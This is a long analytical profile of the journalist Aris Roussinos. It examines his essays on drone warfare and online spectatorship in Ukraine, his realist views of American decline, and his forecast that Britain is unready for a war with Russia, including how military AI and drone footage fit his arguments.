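# Aris Roussinos on drones, artificial intelligence and the rivalry between America and China

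## Who Aris Roussinos is and what he has written about technology

Aris Roussinos is a British-Greek journalist who writes a column for UnHerd, a British online opinion magazine. He covered wars in the Middle East and Africa during the 2010s, mostly for the New York media company Vice. His essays deal with war, the decline of American power and the weakness of the British state. He writes about technology as part of those subjects, discussing the cameras that fighters carry, the arms industry that Britain has allowed to decline and the American equipment that European armies depend on. He appears to have written no essay about artificial intelligence (AI), but his arguments are still relevant to it because a country's ability to use AI in war depends partly on things he has written about for years, such as industrial capacity and reliance on another state's equipment.

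### From war reporter to columnist

Roussinos finished studying anthropology at Durham University in 2004 and took a master's degree in social and cultural anthropology at Oxford in 2005. He became a war reporter during the Arab Spring, the uprisings against Arab governments that spread in 2011. His publisher, Penguin, says his coverage included the revolutions in Tunisia and Bahrain, the war in Libya, the coup in Egypt, the conflict in Syria and the fighting in Sudan's South Kordofan and Blue Nile regions.

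He did much of this as a freelance living alongside rebels. In 2013 he told TVBEurope, a trade magazine for broadcasters, that after the Arab Spring a freelance's only choice was to attach himself to rebel groups, mainly for financial reasons. The fighters, he said, fed him and looked after him for free as long as he showed their point of view to the world. This let him observe them closely, but it also gave them an interest in what he filmed, which matters when he draws on those years as evidence.

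For *Ground Zero Mali: The Battle of Gao* he travelled with government soldiers as they fought Islamists of the Mujao group for buildings in a northern Malian town. He paid for the four-week trip himself. Vice put the film online, and it won the 2013 Rory Peck Award for News, a prize for freelances. He told TVBEurope that the troops were untrained, that the jihadists they faced were younger and better trained, and that a French soldier had shot dead a boy of about fifteen who had pointed a rifle at them. He filmed with a model of Canon camcorder that he had seen al-Qaeda prefer in Syria, while the soldiers around him filmed one another for Facebook.

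*Rebels* (Roussinos, 2014) draws on three years of such journeys and is part travelogue, part eyewitness history. The publisher describes fighters who starve for days when supplies fail and ride into battle stoned, listening to the pop singer Craig David, and promises readers the "hidden truth" that war is fun.

He joined Vice at 31 and stayed for seven years. Vice's list of his later work includes coverage of Cameroon's war over the English language and the last battle against the Islamic State (Isis) in Syria, and ends in the spring of 2020 with migrants on the Greek border. By the end of that year he was writing for UnHerd.

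His own account of the change is "My part in Vice's downfall", which UnHerd ran in May 2023 as Vice was closing its flagship news programme. In it Roussinos describes a method that rested on cheap equipment. Reporters with handheld stills cameras that also shot video gave breaking news the look of cinema, and they talked to the viewer as a friend would. The combat footage was bait. It drew teenagers into long films about rebel courts in Syria or the civil war in South Sudan, and he cites YouTube views and comments as proof that they wanted the detail. (Those figures show that people clicked on films about distant wars. They cannot separate an appetite for the analysis from an appetite for the shooting.)

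Roussinos says he saw Isis copy Vice's style once young Westerners had taken over the group's video output, setting the same kind of footage to hypnotic music. Its fighters wrote to him on Twitter to criticise his films, recruit him or threaten to behead him. He appeared in three Isis videos. Two reused extracts from his work, and the third showed fighters firing on his car. He thinks Isis won the contest of images because it had a state's resources and could stage combat for the camera. He saw the resemblance first-hand, but it is less clear that he saw its cause. Two groups of young men raised on the internet and using the same cameras might have arrived at a similar style independently, which the essay does not consider. Still, the reuse of his footage and the messages about his films show that Isis was studying Vice closely.

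Roussinos says money problems finished Vice. Rivals learned to imitate its look within a few years, nobody found a way to make expensive foreign reporting pay for itself, and after 2016 American viewers turned to their own country's quarrels. He adds that young men who want to see combat can now watch clips from Ukraine on Twitter.

The essay describes how his views changed but gives no particular reason for his leaving the job. He began with "impeccably liberal assumptions" about how the world worked, and years among tribal, religious and ethnic conflicts broke them down. He writes, "I thought I could change the world: instead the world changed me." He cannot decide whether this was for good or ill. A sceptic could reply that a reporter who seeks out civil wars will see much ethnic conflict and little of the places where different groups live together peacefully. That limits how far his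 experience alone can support his conclusions, though it does not make them false.

### The political ideas behind the essays

Realism, in the study of international relations, is the view that states act mainly from interest and power, whatever values they profess. In "The fantasy of British defence", Roussinos (2025) applied this view to a proposal to send British troops to Ukraine to enforce a peace deal. He argued that Britain had rebuilt its army to serve in America's wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and would need three to five years to prepare it for this task. Even then, the mission would take troops away from Estonia and leave no reserve for an emergency. Washington had refused to back such a force, and Moscow had refused to accept one. In his view, the prime minister was offering Kyiv something he did not have, because the force would be only a tripwire with nothing to back it up.

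Realism holds that states act mainly from interest, but Roussinos complains that British and European leaders spent decades acting on sentiment. His realism therefore works more as advice to governments than as a description of what they do. His explanation is that the careers of individual officials and experts conflicted with their countries' interests. Those who ran European security owed their posts to their belief in dependence on America, and admitting the mistake would hasten their own replacement.

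Roussinos describes the United States since 1945 as a hegemon, a state whose power sets the rules for others. He wrote "Britain's Atlantic subordination" (2026) while President Trump was pressing Denmark to give up Greenland. He argues that Britain could not defend Denmark, and so would not, because it had tied its own security too closely to Washington. He concludes that a continent "can be bought with lanyards". In his account, American power in Europe works through rewards (titles, fellowships and invitations to conferences) as well as threats.

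One sentence of that essay comes close to the subject of technology. European governments had answered Trump's demands for higher defence spending partly by buying American arms, but Roussinos writes that "logistical and technical dependence on Washington" is worth little when Washington is the aggressor. The reasoning is that equipment that needs a foreign supplier's parts, data or permission protects its owner only against enemies the supplier also opposes. Much the same reasoning would apply to military software or to an AI model running on American servers. Roussinos does not extend it that far, and he mentions neither AI nor drones in the essay.

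The argument also doesn't settle what a weaker state should do. Roussinos says Poland and the Baltic countries hold to the American alliance for reasons "as much sentimental as rational", though he grants that history and geography give them more excuse than Britain has. But for a country on Russia's border, a doubtful American guarantee may still be the best protection available, and if so, keeping it is also a realist choice.

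Post-liberalism is a family of views holding that liberal individualism and free markets have failed, and that the state should protect nation, community and industry. Roussinos began writing about it before he moved to UnHerd. In January 2019 he reported for Vice from Hungary on how Viktor Orbán, then its prime minister, was winning support through social policy. That June, the American magazine Tablet published his essay "America's Illiberal Pretenders and Europe's Post-Liberal States". In a summary under the headline, Tablet tied liberalism's final collapse to the collapse of American empire, and called this a hard outcome for American conservatives to cheer on. The magazine also said he was writing a book on post-liberal politics in Europe.

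The pairing of the two collapses matters for his later work. Plenty of liberals believe that America is losing its dominance without thinking that liberalism has failed at home. But if liberal ideas spread mainly because the strongest state held them, a weaker America means weaker liberalism everywhere, and European states will have to find other grounds for their policies. The historical claim that liberalism spread this way would need its own evidence, since liberal parties and institutions in Britain and France are older than American dominance.

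### Military AI, autonomous weapons and piloted drones

Military AI is software that does work in war that once needed human judgement, such as finding targets, steering weapons or planning operations. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Not every drone uses military AI or is an autonomous weapon.

A small shop-bought quadcopter that drops grenades is a remote-controlled weapon if a soldier flies it by video, finds the target and decides to attack. If jamming cut the radio link close to the target, software on board could recognise the vehicle the pilot had chosen and steer the rest of the way. That steering is military AI, but the drone is not yet an autonomous weapon, because a person approved the attack. It becomes one if its owners send it out to search an area and strike whatever its software classes as a tank. Military AI also includes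 programs that don't control weapons, such as those that sort satellite photographs or plan supply routes.

The distinction is less clear in practice. An officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in a few minutes has consented to each attack but may not have thought about any of them. The three quadcopters could also look identical from the outside, and a video of the explosion may not show whether a pilot or a program chose the victim.

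This affects how far any argument about drones also applies to artificial intelligence. Small aircraft can be cheap, let a poor army strike an expensive one, and supply the internet with film even when a human pilots them. Whether software can tell a soldier from a farmer, and who is responsible when it cannot, are separate questions, and a writer may say a good deal about drones without addressing either.

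### What he has written on AI and drones

UnHerd publishes a lot about AI, and its "AI" tag page counted 101 pieces in September 2026. UnHerd credited the twelve newest, which went back to the middle of May, to other writers, including the economist Yanis Varoufakis on chatbots and false consciousness and the columnist Wolfgang Munchau on AI debt and the next financial crash. Those twelve prove little about the rest, and the titles of Roussinos's own essays are better evidence. UnHerd's archive for July 2022 to May 2024 has about fifty of his essays, on Ukraine, Gaza, Ireland, the monarchy, the Conservative Party and Britain's rainforests, and no title mentions AI. The closest are two essays on the ownership of Twitter, from the weeks after Elon Musk bought it.

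More recently, Roussinos has written mostly about Britain. RealClearWorld, an American site that collects commentary, lists six of his essays from 2025, on British politics, immigration and Syria. UnHerd's contributors page shows that in the early summer of 2026 he was writing about Belfast, the death of Henry Nowak and the Labour politician Andy Burnham. By September he was writing about a revolt in the English village of Piddington, and that piece was still on UnHerd's front page in November. The same two pages also listed pieces on AI by other writers. Glenn Loury and Richard Hanania had published theirs in April, and Munchau had a new column in November on what "AI doomsters" get wrong.

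Roussinos does not seem to have written an essay devoted to AI, which would be hard to miss. He may have mentioned it in essays on other subjects, where titles and tags would not show it. His colleagues write about AI freely, so the most likely explanation is that his interests lie elsewhere. The lack of such an essay is not evidence that he thinks the technology is unimportant, overrated or dangerous.

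He has said more about technology in general. He took part in UnHerd's public discussion *The Case for Anglofuturism* (March 2025), on whether Britain could combine national tradition with rapid technological progress. The magazine credits him with coining the term "Anglofuturism", which was the name of his 2022 programme for national renewal. In his essays on defence, technology mostly means the capacity to make and maintain arms. In his 2025 essay he calls the fighting in Ukraine a war of "industrial capacity and manpower" and doesn't mention drones, although both armies were by then using them in very large numbers. This is consistent with his argument, since people have to build and fly the drones, but it is unclear how much he thinks drones have changed the need for men and factories.

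In February 2026, UnHerd's tag page for drones listed twelve pieces. Three were by the journalist David Patrikarakos and one was by Roussinos, "How the Ukraine war became a spectator sport", published on 15 May 2023. Twelve days earlier, Roussinos had written about bored young men watching the war on Twitter.

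## Drones, cameras and spectators in the Ukraine war

"How the Ukraine war became a spectator sport" is about people who watch soldiers die on their phones. It opens with Thomas Hardy's poem on the Titanic, in which the ship and the iceberg take shape far apart and are fated to meet. Roussinos thinks war and social media were on a similar course. He sees the Syrian war as a rehearsal for their meeting in Ukraine.

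### How a death becomes a video

The essay, which UnHerd published in May 2023, starts with the consumer drones that both armies fly over the trenches to watch the enemy and find targets. A report from Ukraine in UnHerd (2023) that July put the price of one popular model, the Chinese-made DJI Mavic 3, at around $3,000. Soldiers rig these drones to drop grenades, a tactic that Roussinos traces to Isis in Syria and Iraq. The pilot can find and chase one man, kill him and keep the video.

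Roussinos then discusses the people who watch drone footage. The drone hovers a short way above its victim, who may look up into the lens in his last seconds. Viewers see him as the pilot does ("you are the drone"), which gives them an illusion of power over life and death. Supporters share the clips with jokes. Roussinos cites a Reddit group called DronedOrc, "orc" being an insult for Russian soldiers, and video titles that mock men as they die or kill themselves. Some people donate 3D-printed fins for the grenades, inscribed with personal messages. This is participatory war, in which distant civilians use their phones to watch and share footage, help fund the fighting or identify targets.

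Roussinos compares the audience for these videos to crowds at a Roman arena. To head off the charge of sympathy for Russia, he writes, "I want Ukraine to win the war", and he accepts that Ukrainians will have to kill thousands more Russians to do it. He objects to people watching the videos, not to drones or to arming Ukraine. He grants that the people who collect the videos are a fringe of those who follow the war, which fits awkwardly with his ending, where he says everyone on the internet has become a participant in a worldwide war without end.

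### The "weapon system" of 2021

The essay quotes an earlier one, Roussinos (2021), written in March 2021, almost a year before Russia's full-scale invasion. In it he discussed *Surrogate Warfare*, a book by the security scholars Andreas Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli, and described how Turkey had used social media during its interventions in Libya and in Karabakh, a territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in 2020. Turkey opened accounts that looked like those of independent online analysts and filled them with film from its armed drones, and online journalists eagerly shared it. He wrote that the drone, the camera and the person sharing the film became "a single, integrated weapon system, a hybrid semi-autonomous proxy".

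The book's idea of a surrogate explains "semi-autonomous" better than the meaning a reader in 2026 could easily assume, a drone that picks some of its own targets. The passage describes no software that chooses whom to attack. GCSP's *The transformation of warfare in the 21st century* (2019), a notice from the Geneva research centre that hosted a discussion with the two scholars, defines surrogate warfare as handing the burdens of war to "human and/or technological substitutes". Turkey used both kinds of substitute. Ankara controlled the aircraft and the accounts, but the autonomy lay with the people who shared the film for reasons of their own. Roussinos counted himself among such sharers, writing that Isis had relied on journalists, "including me", to spread its propaganda.

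By 2023 he was using the sentence slightly differently. In the 2021 essay a government sets up the arrangement and outsiders serve it, often without meaning to, whereas in the later one enthusiasts drive it themselves for pleasure. Some of the people who fought over the Karabakh war online had a further motive, a personal stake in the outcome. Chernobrov's *Diasporas as cyberwarriors*, a study of Armenians and Azerbaijanis abroad who took part, quotes an eighteen-year-old in the United States who saw the conflict as a war for information as much as for land. The picture of a bored crowd in an arena doesn't fit people like him well.

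### What he takes from *Radical War* and Baudrillard

Roussinos relies on *Radical War* (2022), by the academics Matthew Ford and Andrew Hoskins, for his theory of the spectator. They argue that smartphones and online platforms have removed the separation between fighting a war and following it. He quotes their view that war is now "principally about managing the attention of populations", and that the new technology is "replacing the rifle as the weapon of choice" for people who take part in war en masse.

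In a *Book Review* for the London School of Economics, Timcke (2022) found considerable merit in the argument that phone data can help armies find targets, but thought the line about the rifle overplayed. As Timcke quotes it, the line concerns only the smartphone, whereas Roussinos applies it to "the smartphone and the drone camera". This makes the claim more plausible, because armed drones do kill people, but also less clear, because a drone carrying a grenade is an ordinary weapon that can be explained without a theory of media.

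Timcke also wanted finer distinctions among those whom the book calls participants, and Roussinos's essay needs them too. A man in Ohio who laughs at a clip has no effect on the front, but if he pays for a fin, he contributes a small part of a munition. A Ukrainian who reports the position of Russian troops through the eVorog app may cause a strike that afternoon, and may lose some of the legal protection that civilians have in war. Ford discusses that last case in a later book, *War in the Smartphone Age*. In Swedish Defence University's *How smartphones are changing the reality of war* (2025), he sums up his view by saying that war "is still about tanks, bombs and trenches", with a digital overlay that changes how people experience and fight it. Roussinos, by contrast, had written that the phone and the drone camera "have changed war entirely".

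Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist, argued that the Gulf War of 1991 had become an event on screens, in which "the virtual has overtaken the actual". Roussinos applies this idea to America's domestic quarrels, not to Ukraine, where it would fit badly. The student journal Brown Political Review contrasts the scripted television coverage of the Gulf War with drone footage from Ukraine, where the sight of a mutilated body overwhelms any government's story and viewers sometimes cannot tell which side the dead man was on.

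### The record for deaths on camera

Roussinos writes that the war "must hold the record" for individual deaths caught on film. He gives no count, but infers this from the number of drones and the scale of the killing, which he puts at over 100,000 dead on each side by May 2023. Neither army was publishing its losses in full at the time.

Hoskins and Shchelin (2022), in *The War Feed*, had reached much the same view a few months earlier, also without a count. Their article does allow a rough comparison. Mnemonic, which preserves evidence of possible war crimes, gathered between 3.5 and 4 million records during ten years of war in Syria, or about a thousand a day. In the first 80 days of the 2022 invasion it gathered half a million, or more than six thousand a day. These records include tweets and photographs, and many will show no death, so they support Roussinos only indirectly.

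Figures from 2026 support the claim much more strongly. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's statement that its drones had hit more than 2 million Russian targets that year by mid-November, with recorded evidence of every strike. The ministry said the hits killed or seriously injured more than 320,000 soldiers. If only one in ten of them died, Ukraine alone filmed some 32,000 deaths in less than eleven months. The ministry has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers, and the specialists who check the videos work for a government-backed programme. But even if the true figures are much lower, it's hard to think of an earlier war with as many filmed deaths, because earlier armies rarely had cameras on their weapons.

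Soldiers upload the videos of these deaths to a military system, and only some reach social media. Counting the videos there would be a poor measure of how many of these deaths the public has seen because, as Brown Political Review notes, people often pass off video game footage as real drone strikes.

### What the footage is used for

Roussinos also claims that the subculture around these clips "serves no analytical function whatsoever". He argues that one clip of a man dying in an unnamed ditch looks much like another, and that viewers cannot learn from it who is winning. He could have added that armies publish their hits but not their misses, so even a thousand clips would not show how often drones succeed.

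The same footage is very useful to the people fighting. *HUNGER* (2025), an article on consumer drones in war, quotes Olga Danylyuk's description of a squad that first appears as a flicker of light in thermal imaging. The drone sends that image to the tablet of an enemy hiding nearby, then films the soldiers' deaths from above.

Ukraine has since built a reward scheme, Army of Drones Bonus, around such videos. Troops upload film of a strike to DELTA, the software that gives Ukrainian commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, check what the drone hit before the unit earns points, which it can spend on equipment in an online market. The business site Delo.ua reported in June 2026 that more than 400 units had used the current version to order drones and jamming equipment worth 33 billion hryvnias in less than a year.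 By November the National Guard had collected over 1.7 million points, according to the state news agency Ukrinform (2026), which valued them at $195 million, or about $115 each.

The ministry can change what units aim at by changing the points it awards for each target. For example, Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that, from 4 December, short-range air defence units earn five times as many points for hitting one of Russia's new jet-powered drones as for hitting an older piston-engined one.

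Averre writes that the archive also helps commanders, engineers "and even AI systems" learn what works, and that Kyiv is offering it to allies who want to develop military AI. Developers need many reliably labelled images to train software to recognise a tank or a truck, and verified clips provide them. Targeting is therefore an obvious use for the footage, though Averre refers to AI in general.

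Roussinos's judgement still holds for the fans he was writing about on Reddit and Twitter, who contribute nothing when they share a clip that the army already has. But it would be wrong to extend it to the footage itself. Members of the public have also made good use of images from the war. Timcke mentions hobbyists who use smartphone photographs to count destroyed equipment, and pictures that revealed Russian war crimes in Mariupol. That work depends on knowing the time and place of each picture, which the clips Roussinos describes leave out.

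Roussinos also doubts that the videos help Ukraine as propaganda, and Hoskins and Shchelin give him some support. Ukraine's interior ministry ran a channel on the messaging app Telegram called "Look for Your Own", which showed captured and dead Russian soldiers to three-quarters of a million subscribers. Hoskins and Shchelin argue that it failed to demoralise the Russian public, who took it as proof that Ukrainians hated them, though this is an interpretation of Russian opinion rather than a measurement of it. Imitators soon appeared on the Russian side. The clips may still help to raise money. Volunteers on Telegram collect for drones, vehicles and rifles, and in 2022 the Russian side seemed to do this more than the Ukrainian side.

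### Whether social media exists to make enemies

The third claim is the broadest. Roussinos suggests that making and destroying enemies is "perhaps" what social media "is actually for". As evidence, he says that the most popular posts on Twitter humiliate political opponents, and that liberals minded Elon Musk's purchase of the site only because they thought of it as a weapon.

Even if Roussinos is right about what people enjoy on Twitter, that would show an effect of the service, not its purpose. A company can build a service to sell advertising and find that quarrels keep people on it. Telegram, by comparison, has no algorithm that hides or promotes channels, according to Hoskins and Shchelin. Users subscribe to what they want to see, and a channel's owner can switch off comments. Many users choose channels that celebrate the other side's dead. This suggests that the appetite Roussinos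 describes is real, but that it can come from the users and the war, with little help from the medium's design. Telegram also carries appeals for humanitarian aid, and in Chernobrov's study people used social media to honour their own soldiers as well as to attack the enemy.

Roussinos argues that Americans who hate one another rarely fight because each side watches others commit violence on its behalf, which "relieves the urge". His example is Kyle Rittenhouse, who shot dead two men during unrest in Wisconsin in 2020 and became a hero to many conservatives. But he also mentions an American whom watching had plainly not calmed, who fought alongside Kurdish forces in Syria, went home and later went to prison for an online call to arms. And in 2021 Roussinos had called Twitter "the recruiting sergeant for the Islamic State", because its images of war drew young Westerners to Syria to fight.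 Images of violence may well calm some people and rouse others, but unless Roussinos explains when each happens, his theory fits both peace and bloodshed.

### When software steers or chooses

The drones in the 2023 essay have human pilots, and Roussinos does not discuss what would change if they did not. If software only steers the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link, somebody has still decided to kill a particular man, so the argument hardly changes. But the same link carries the video, so the final seconds that Roussinos finds unbearable might go unseen unless a second drone was filming.

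The essay's argument would be harder to apply to an autonomous weapon. "You are the drone" has its force because the viewer looks through the eyes of somebody who made a choice. If a program made the choice, the viewer would not be in any particular person's position. The jokes would be just as cruel and the complaint against them would still apply, but the essay gives no basis for deciding who is responsible for the death. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), published by IISS, a London institute for defence research, separates the worry that governments will use force more readily when their operators are far from danger from the worry that a machine will decide to kill. Roussinos discussed the first at length in 2021, when he argued that drones and local proxies spare intervening states the casualties that might have made them stop. Neither of his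 essays discusses the second.

Film of strikes can also train the software that guides later strikes. Hoskins now leads WARSHARE, a research project on digital participation in war, whose page *Drone ecology and AI war* uses the name "Betawar" for this constant experiment with battlefield data. He argues there that drones and AI have displaced the smartphone-centred war that he and Ford described in *Radical War*. If so, people who share the film online matter less than Roussinos thought, because the copy that improves the weapon sits in a military archive. The page sets out a research programme but does not yet report results.

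Ukraine's published totals do not show how far AI guidance has spread. Recorded hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, but the count does not separate drones that a pilot flew all the way from those that steered themselves. Part of the rise may also come from better record-keeping, because units that earn points for filmed hits have good reason to film and upload them all.

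### The dispute over whether drones have transformed war

In October 2020, days into the Karabakh war, Roussinos was more cautious than he later became. He wrote in UnHerd (2020) that Turkish drones had shown how exposed tanks were, but he saw "no clear answers yet" and thought the tank was "probably not" dead, since nothing else could take and hold ground so well.

Several scholars went further and doubted that drones had changed much. *Implicazioni politiche dell'uso dei droni* (2021), a study on the website of Italy's foreign ministry, examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Karabakh. It argued that modern armies already survive by hiding and by suppressing enemy fire, and that drones are one more step in that contest. Air defences can shoot them down, jamming can disable them, and they need support from other forces to be effective. The study found that drones had not shifted the balance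 towards the attacker. *Beware the Hype*, by the German military AI research group DAIO, covered the same three wars and the earlier fighting in Ukraine, and warned planners against relying too much on any single weapon.

These studies covered wars in which the best-known drones were large armed aircraft, expensive and few in number. Ukraine and Russia later used small drones as ammunition. By 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025), both armies had set up mass production and saturated the front with drones. The anthropologist Taras Fedirko writes in *Is Ukraine the future of war?* (2026) that a year later drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, far more than artillery, and that the front line had blurred into a "kill zone" 40 kilometres deep.

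So the doubters underrated what cheap drones could do in very large numbers. Air defence and jamming make them less effective, but an army that loses thousands can keep sending more. The finding about attack and defence has held up better, because a strip 40 kilometres deep where drones target anything that moves is at least as dangerous to advancing soldiers as to those dug in.

Fedirko accepts that drones dominate the fighting but rejects the idea that they herald a high-tech age. Ukraine's arms industry collapsed in the 1990s, its allies delivered shells unreliably, and the country has too few young people to recruit. A £200 consumer drone with a grenade attached could replace a missing shell, and large numbers of drones could partly make up for missing infantry. He calls the drone "an austerity technology", and his interviews with soldiers are about depletion, including that of men stuck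 in the kill zone who live on energy drinks brought by cargo drones.

This is closer to what Roussinos wrote before and after 2023 than to the spectator essay. He ended the 2021 piece by suggesting that states used to fighting through proxies might have to return to armies of citizen soldiers once they faced an equal opponent. Ukraine had to do so within a year, and Fedirko argues that it still needs such an army despite its drones. Drones can reinforce a thinly held line for a while, but they cannot make up for the shortage of recruits, and the draft that does supply recruits is weakening the government's legitimacy.

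## American decline, China and Britain's unreadiness for war

"Will Britain lose World War Three?", a special report that Roussinos (2024) wrote for UnHerd, is also about shortages of men and shells, this time in the British army. He sees "a very real risk" that British politicians will commit the army to a land war against Russia in eastern Europe within five years. He thinks Britain is on course to lose without American support.

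### How Britain could lose

In the scenario he describes, wars on opposite sides of the world compete for the same American forces. His reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. The United States can no longer fight two major wars at once, and if it has to choose, it will fight China.
2. American forces in the Pacific will be weakest compared with China's between late 2026 and the end of 2028, so the danger of a war there is greatest then.
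3. Ukraine will probably have lost by that time, and Russia, after years of full military production, will have good reason to attack Nato's eastern members while America is busy.
4. Britain has promised Nato an armoured division for eastern Europe but has no such division fit to fight, and most of its new vehicles will not arrive before about 2030.
5. Britain no longer has the industry to rebuild an army after early defeats.

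The claim about American priorities comes from Elbridge Colby, a strategist who wants Washington to concentrate on China. Colby had written that America "no longer has a military capable of fighting two concurrent wars", and he wanted Britain to lead Nato in Europe. That week he joined Roussinos and the economist Pippa Malmgren in an UnHerd discussion of the danger of a world war. The Marathon Initiative's *Media Interview* (2024) dates the discussion to 31 January. Roussinos expected Colby to have a major role if Donald Trump returned to office, and in 2025 Colby took charge of policy at the Pentagon.

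The dates come from Justin Bronk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Bronk told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that American procurement mistakes had created the period of weakness in the Pacific. He thought Russia would then have a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" to break Nato.

A war between America and China would most likely be over Taiwan, but only UnHerd's introduction to the piece mentions the island. Roussinos describes China as a naval rival and as "the world's greatest industrial power". He does not discuss Chinese chips, AI or other technology, here or in his essays on Nato, realism and the Atlantic alliance.

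### The state of the British Army

The British Army had 109,600 troops in 2000 and 80,500 in 2022. When Roussinos wrote, it had 76,950, about 30 per cent fewer than in 2000, and was on course to shrink to 73,000. He compares this with the 40,000 troops he says Russia was using to take Avdiivka, a small town in eastern Ukraine. The comparison makes the British Army look small, but if Russia needed that many men for one small town, it is also harder to believe that it could soon take on Nato.

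Roussinos took much of his evidence on equipment from a 2021 parliamentary inquiry. Ben Barry, a retired brigadier, told the inquiry that the division Britain could send would have 30 per cent as many tanks as a Russian tank division, 20 per cent as many anti-tank guided weapons and 15 per cent as much self-propelled artillery. Barry was describing the Russian army before it invaded Ukraine and lost many tanks there. Britain's position had also worsened, because it had given Ukraine 14 Challenger 2 tanks as well as artillery, rocket launchers and anti-tank missiles. Roussinos also cited a study that found the Army would run out of munitions in eight days if it fired at the rate common in Ukraine.

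Replacements would arrive slowly. The Army expected 18 of its upgraded Challenger 3 tanks by November 2027 and all 148 by the end of 2030. It was due to have 27 Boxer armoured vehicles in 2027 and all 623 in 2032. The Ajax, a vehicle that shook so badly that it injured the soldiers inside, might enter service in 2030. Even if deliveries came on time, Britain would have only 18 new tanks in November 2027, about a year before the end of the period that worried Bronk.

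Roussinos is almost as pessimistic about the air. Nato depends on America to destroy enemy anti-aircraft missiles. Without American help, he writes, Britain could no longer expect to control the sky, as it has since the middle of the Second World War. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that Britain might leave the land fighting to its allies and send aircraft and ships.

### How the forecast has fared

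The period that Bronk warned about began in late 2026, but Ukraine is still fighting. Roussinos had reported an "unspoken assumption in military circles" that it might be beaten in 2025 or 2026. In February 2025 he wrote that "Ukraine has lost the war", because America had lost interest, and that a sudden, harsh peace would follow. He had also written in 2024 that American arms had stopped flowing, but Congress approved a large new package that April.

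These mistakes matter because he had argued that Russia could not widen the war while Ukraine was still fighting. If he was right, Russia is still not free to attack Nato, as his scenario requires, even if a crisis in the Pacific comes when he predicted.

Drones also appear only once in the special report, in a list of things the Army should buy, next to armoured vehicles and long-range artillery. One reader complained in the comments that the experts wanted more tanks almost as though the war in Ukraine had never happened. Armies can get small drones much faster than Challenger 3 tanks, so Britain might be able to rearm more quickly than Roussinos supposed, at least with some weapons. It would still need trained pilots, explosives and a supply of parts.

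Most of the special report compares Britain alone with Russia, though Britain would be fighting beside Poland, France, Germany, Finland and others. Roussinos acknowledges this near the end, where he also says that modern war strongly favours the defender. Both points make a Russian victory less likely, yet he does not revise his forecast. He also does not mention nuclear weapons, which Britain and France both have. A Russian government planning to destroy a European army would have to consider whether either country might use them. Nuclear weapons may not deter a small incursion, but they are more likely to deter a war large enough to be called "World War Three".

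UnHerd introduced the piece by warning that it might be too late to guarantee "Britain's survival". That goes well beyond the evidence, which concerns whether a British division could hold its ground in the Baltic states. Matthew Savill, who also works at RUSI, is less alarmed about the defence of Britain itself. In RUSI's *War is forcing Britain to rethink the triple lock*, he agrees that the armed forces have become smaller and more fragile, but adds, "It's not that we can't defend ourselves, it's that we look vulnerable". He worries that a hostile state might try to coerce Britain because its forces no longer look threatening, and that Britain would suffer more than it would like.

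In January 2024 Grant Shapps, then defence secretary, said the world was moving from a post-war to a "pre-war" period and might see conflicts involving Russia, China, Iran and North Korea within five years. Roussinos called this "merely a description of objective reality", but the security scholar Andrew Dorman (2024), in *Are we heading for World War Three*, compared it to George W. Bush's "axis of evil" speech. The comparison is a useful caution, because the hostile states Bush grouped together were not acting together.

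### Whether America is weak or unwilling

Roussinos had made his broader case about American power in "The post-America war has begun", which UnHerd published in November 2023. He argued that America had promised its allies far more than it could deliver, and that "entire nations could be swallowed in the gulf between rhetoric and reality". President Biden had promised to support Ukraine for as long as it took, but within two years that support ran into trouble in Congress. Roussinos thought the promise had encouraged Kyiv to try to regain its 1991 borders when it might have settled for the lines of early 2022. He also cited Gaza, where Biden's officials said they had no power to make Israel stop bombing.

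Much of this is evidence of political deadlock or lack of will rather than a shortage of power. Roussinos says that a more astute president would have restrained Israel from the start, so he must think America had the means to do it. The difference matters for Britain because an election might be enough to restore America's will, but a new president could not soon provide the ships and missiles for two wars if America lacks them.

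He also claimed that neither Russia nor Hamas would have gone to war if they had not thought America was much weaker than before. He offered little evidence of what either was thinking, and Russia had already attacked Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 is better evidence of overstretch. A week into it, Roussinos wrote that it was starting to look like "a reverse Suez". In 1956 Britain and France had captured the Suez Canal within days but failed politically. He argued that Trump had no clear military or political goal. America had prepared for a few days of heavy bombing and had hardly expected Iran to strike back with cheap drones at the Gulf states and at American early-warning sites. Even well-informed analysts could not tell whether the Americans and their partners would run out of interceptor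 missiles before Iran ran out of missiles.

That material limit would affect a war with China, because an interceptor fired over the Gulf is no longer available in the Pacific. But nobody had forced Washington into the war in the Gulf. In January 2024 Roussinos had described an America that was "no longer searching the world for new monsters to slay" and used force with startling meekness. Two years later he was describing an empire "wildly overreaching". A declining power could be cautious at one time and aggressive at another, but if both are signs of decline, it is hard to see what American behaviour would count against the theory.

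Roussinos goes too far when he writes, in discussing the Iran war, that bombing alone has never made a country submit. Serbia withdrew from Kosovo in 1999 after eleven weeks of Nato air strikes, without a ground invasion. Historians disagree about why Serbia gave in, but the case is at least a possible exception.

### Where he parts from other realists

John Mearsheimer, the best-known American realist, blames the war in Ukraine largely on the West for expanding Nato. In "Nato is weakening America", Roussinos (2023) accepts that the expansion was reckless but thinks this explanation fails. Just before the invasion, Moscow had demanded that Nato withdraw its infrastructure from countries that had joined a generation earlier. Roussinos argues that Moscow knew nobody could agree to this, so the supposed last chance for peace was not a real offer. (An impossible demand may also be an opening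 bid, and it does not show that Nato's expansion played no part in Russia's motives.)

Roussinos also disputes the idea that America dragged Europe into confrontation with Russia. European governments pressed a reluctant Biden to send more powerful weapons, much as Britain and France had pressed Obama to intervene in Libya. He calls this "the European tail wagging the American dog". This is awkward for realists, because it means weak states can get a strong one to act against its own judgement.

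The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck had argued that the war restored American dominance over western Europe. Roussinos replied that Europe was "very likely" to end up "functionally autonomous", because America would have to turn its attention to China and its own political conflicts. He allowed that Washington might instead give up its role as global hegemon and draw Europe closer as the rich core of a smaller empire.

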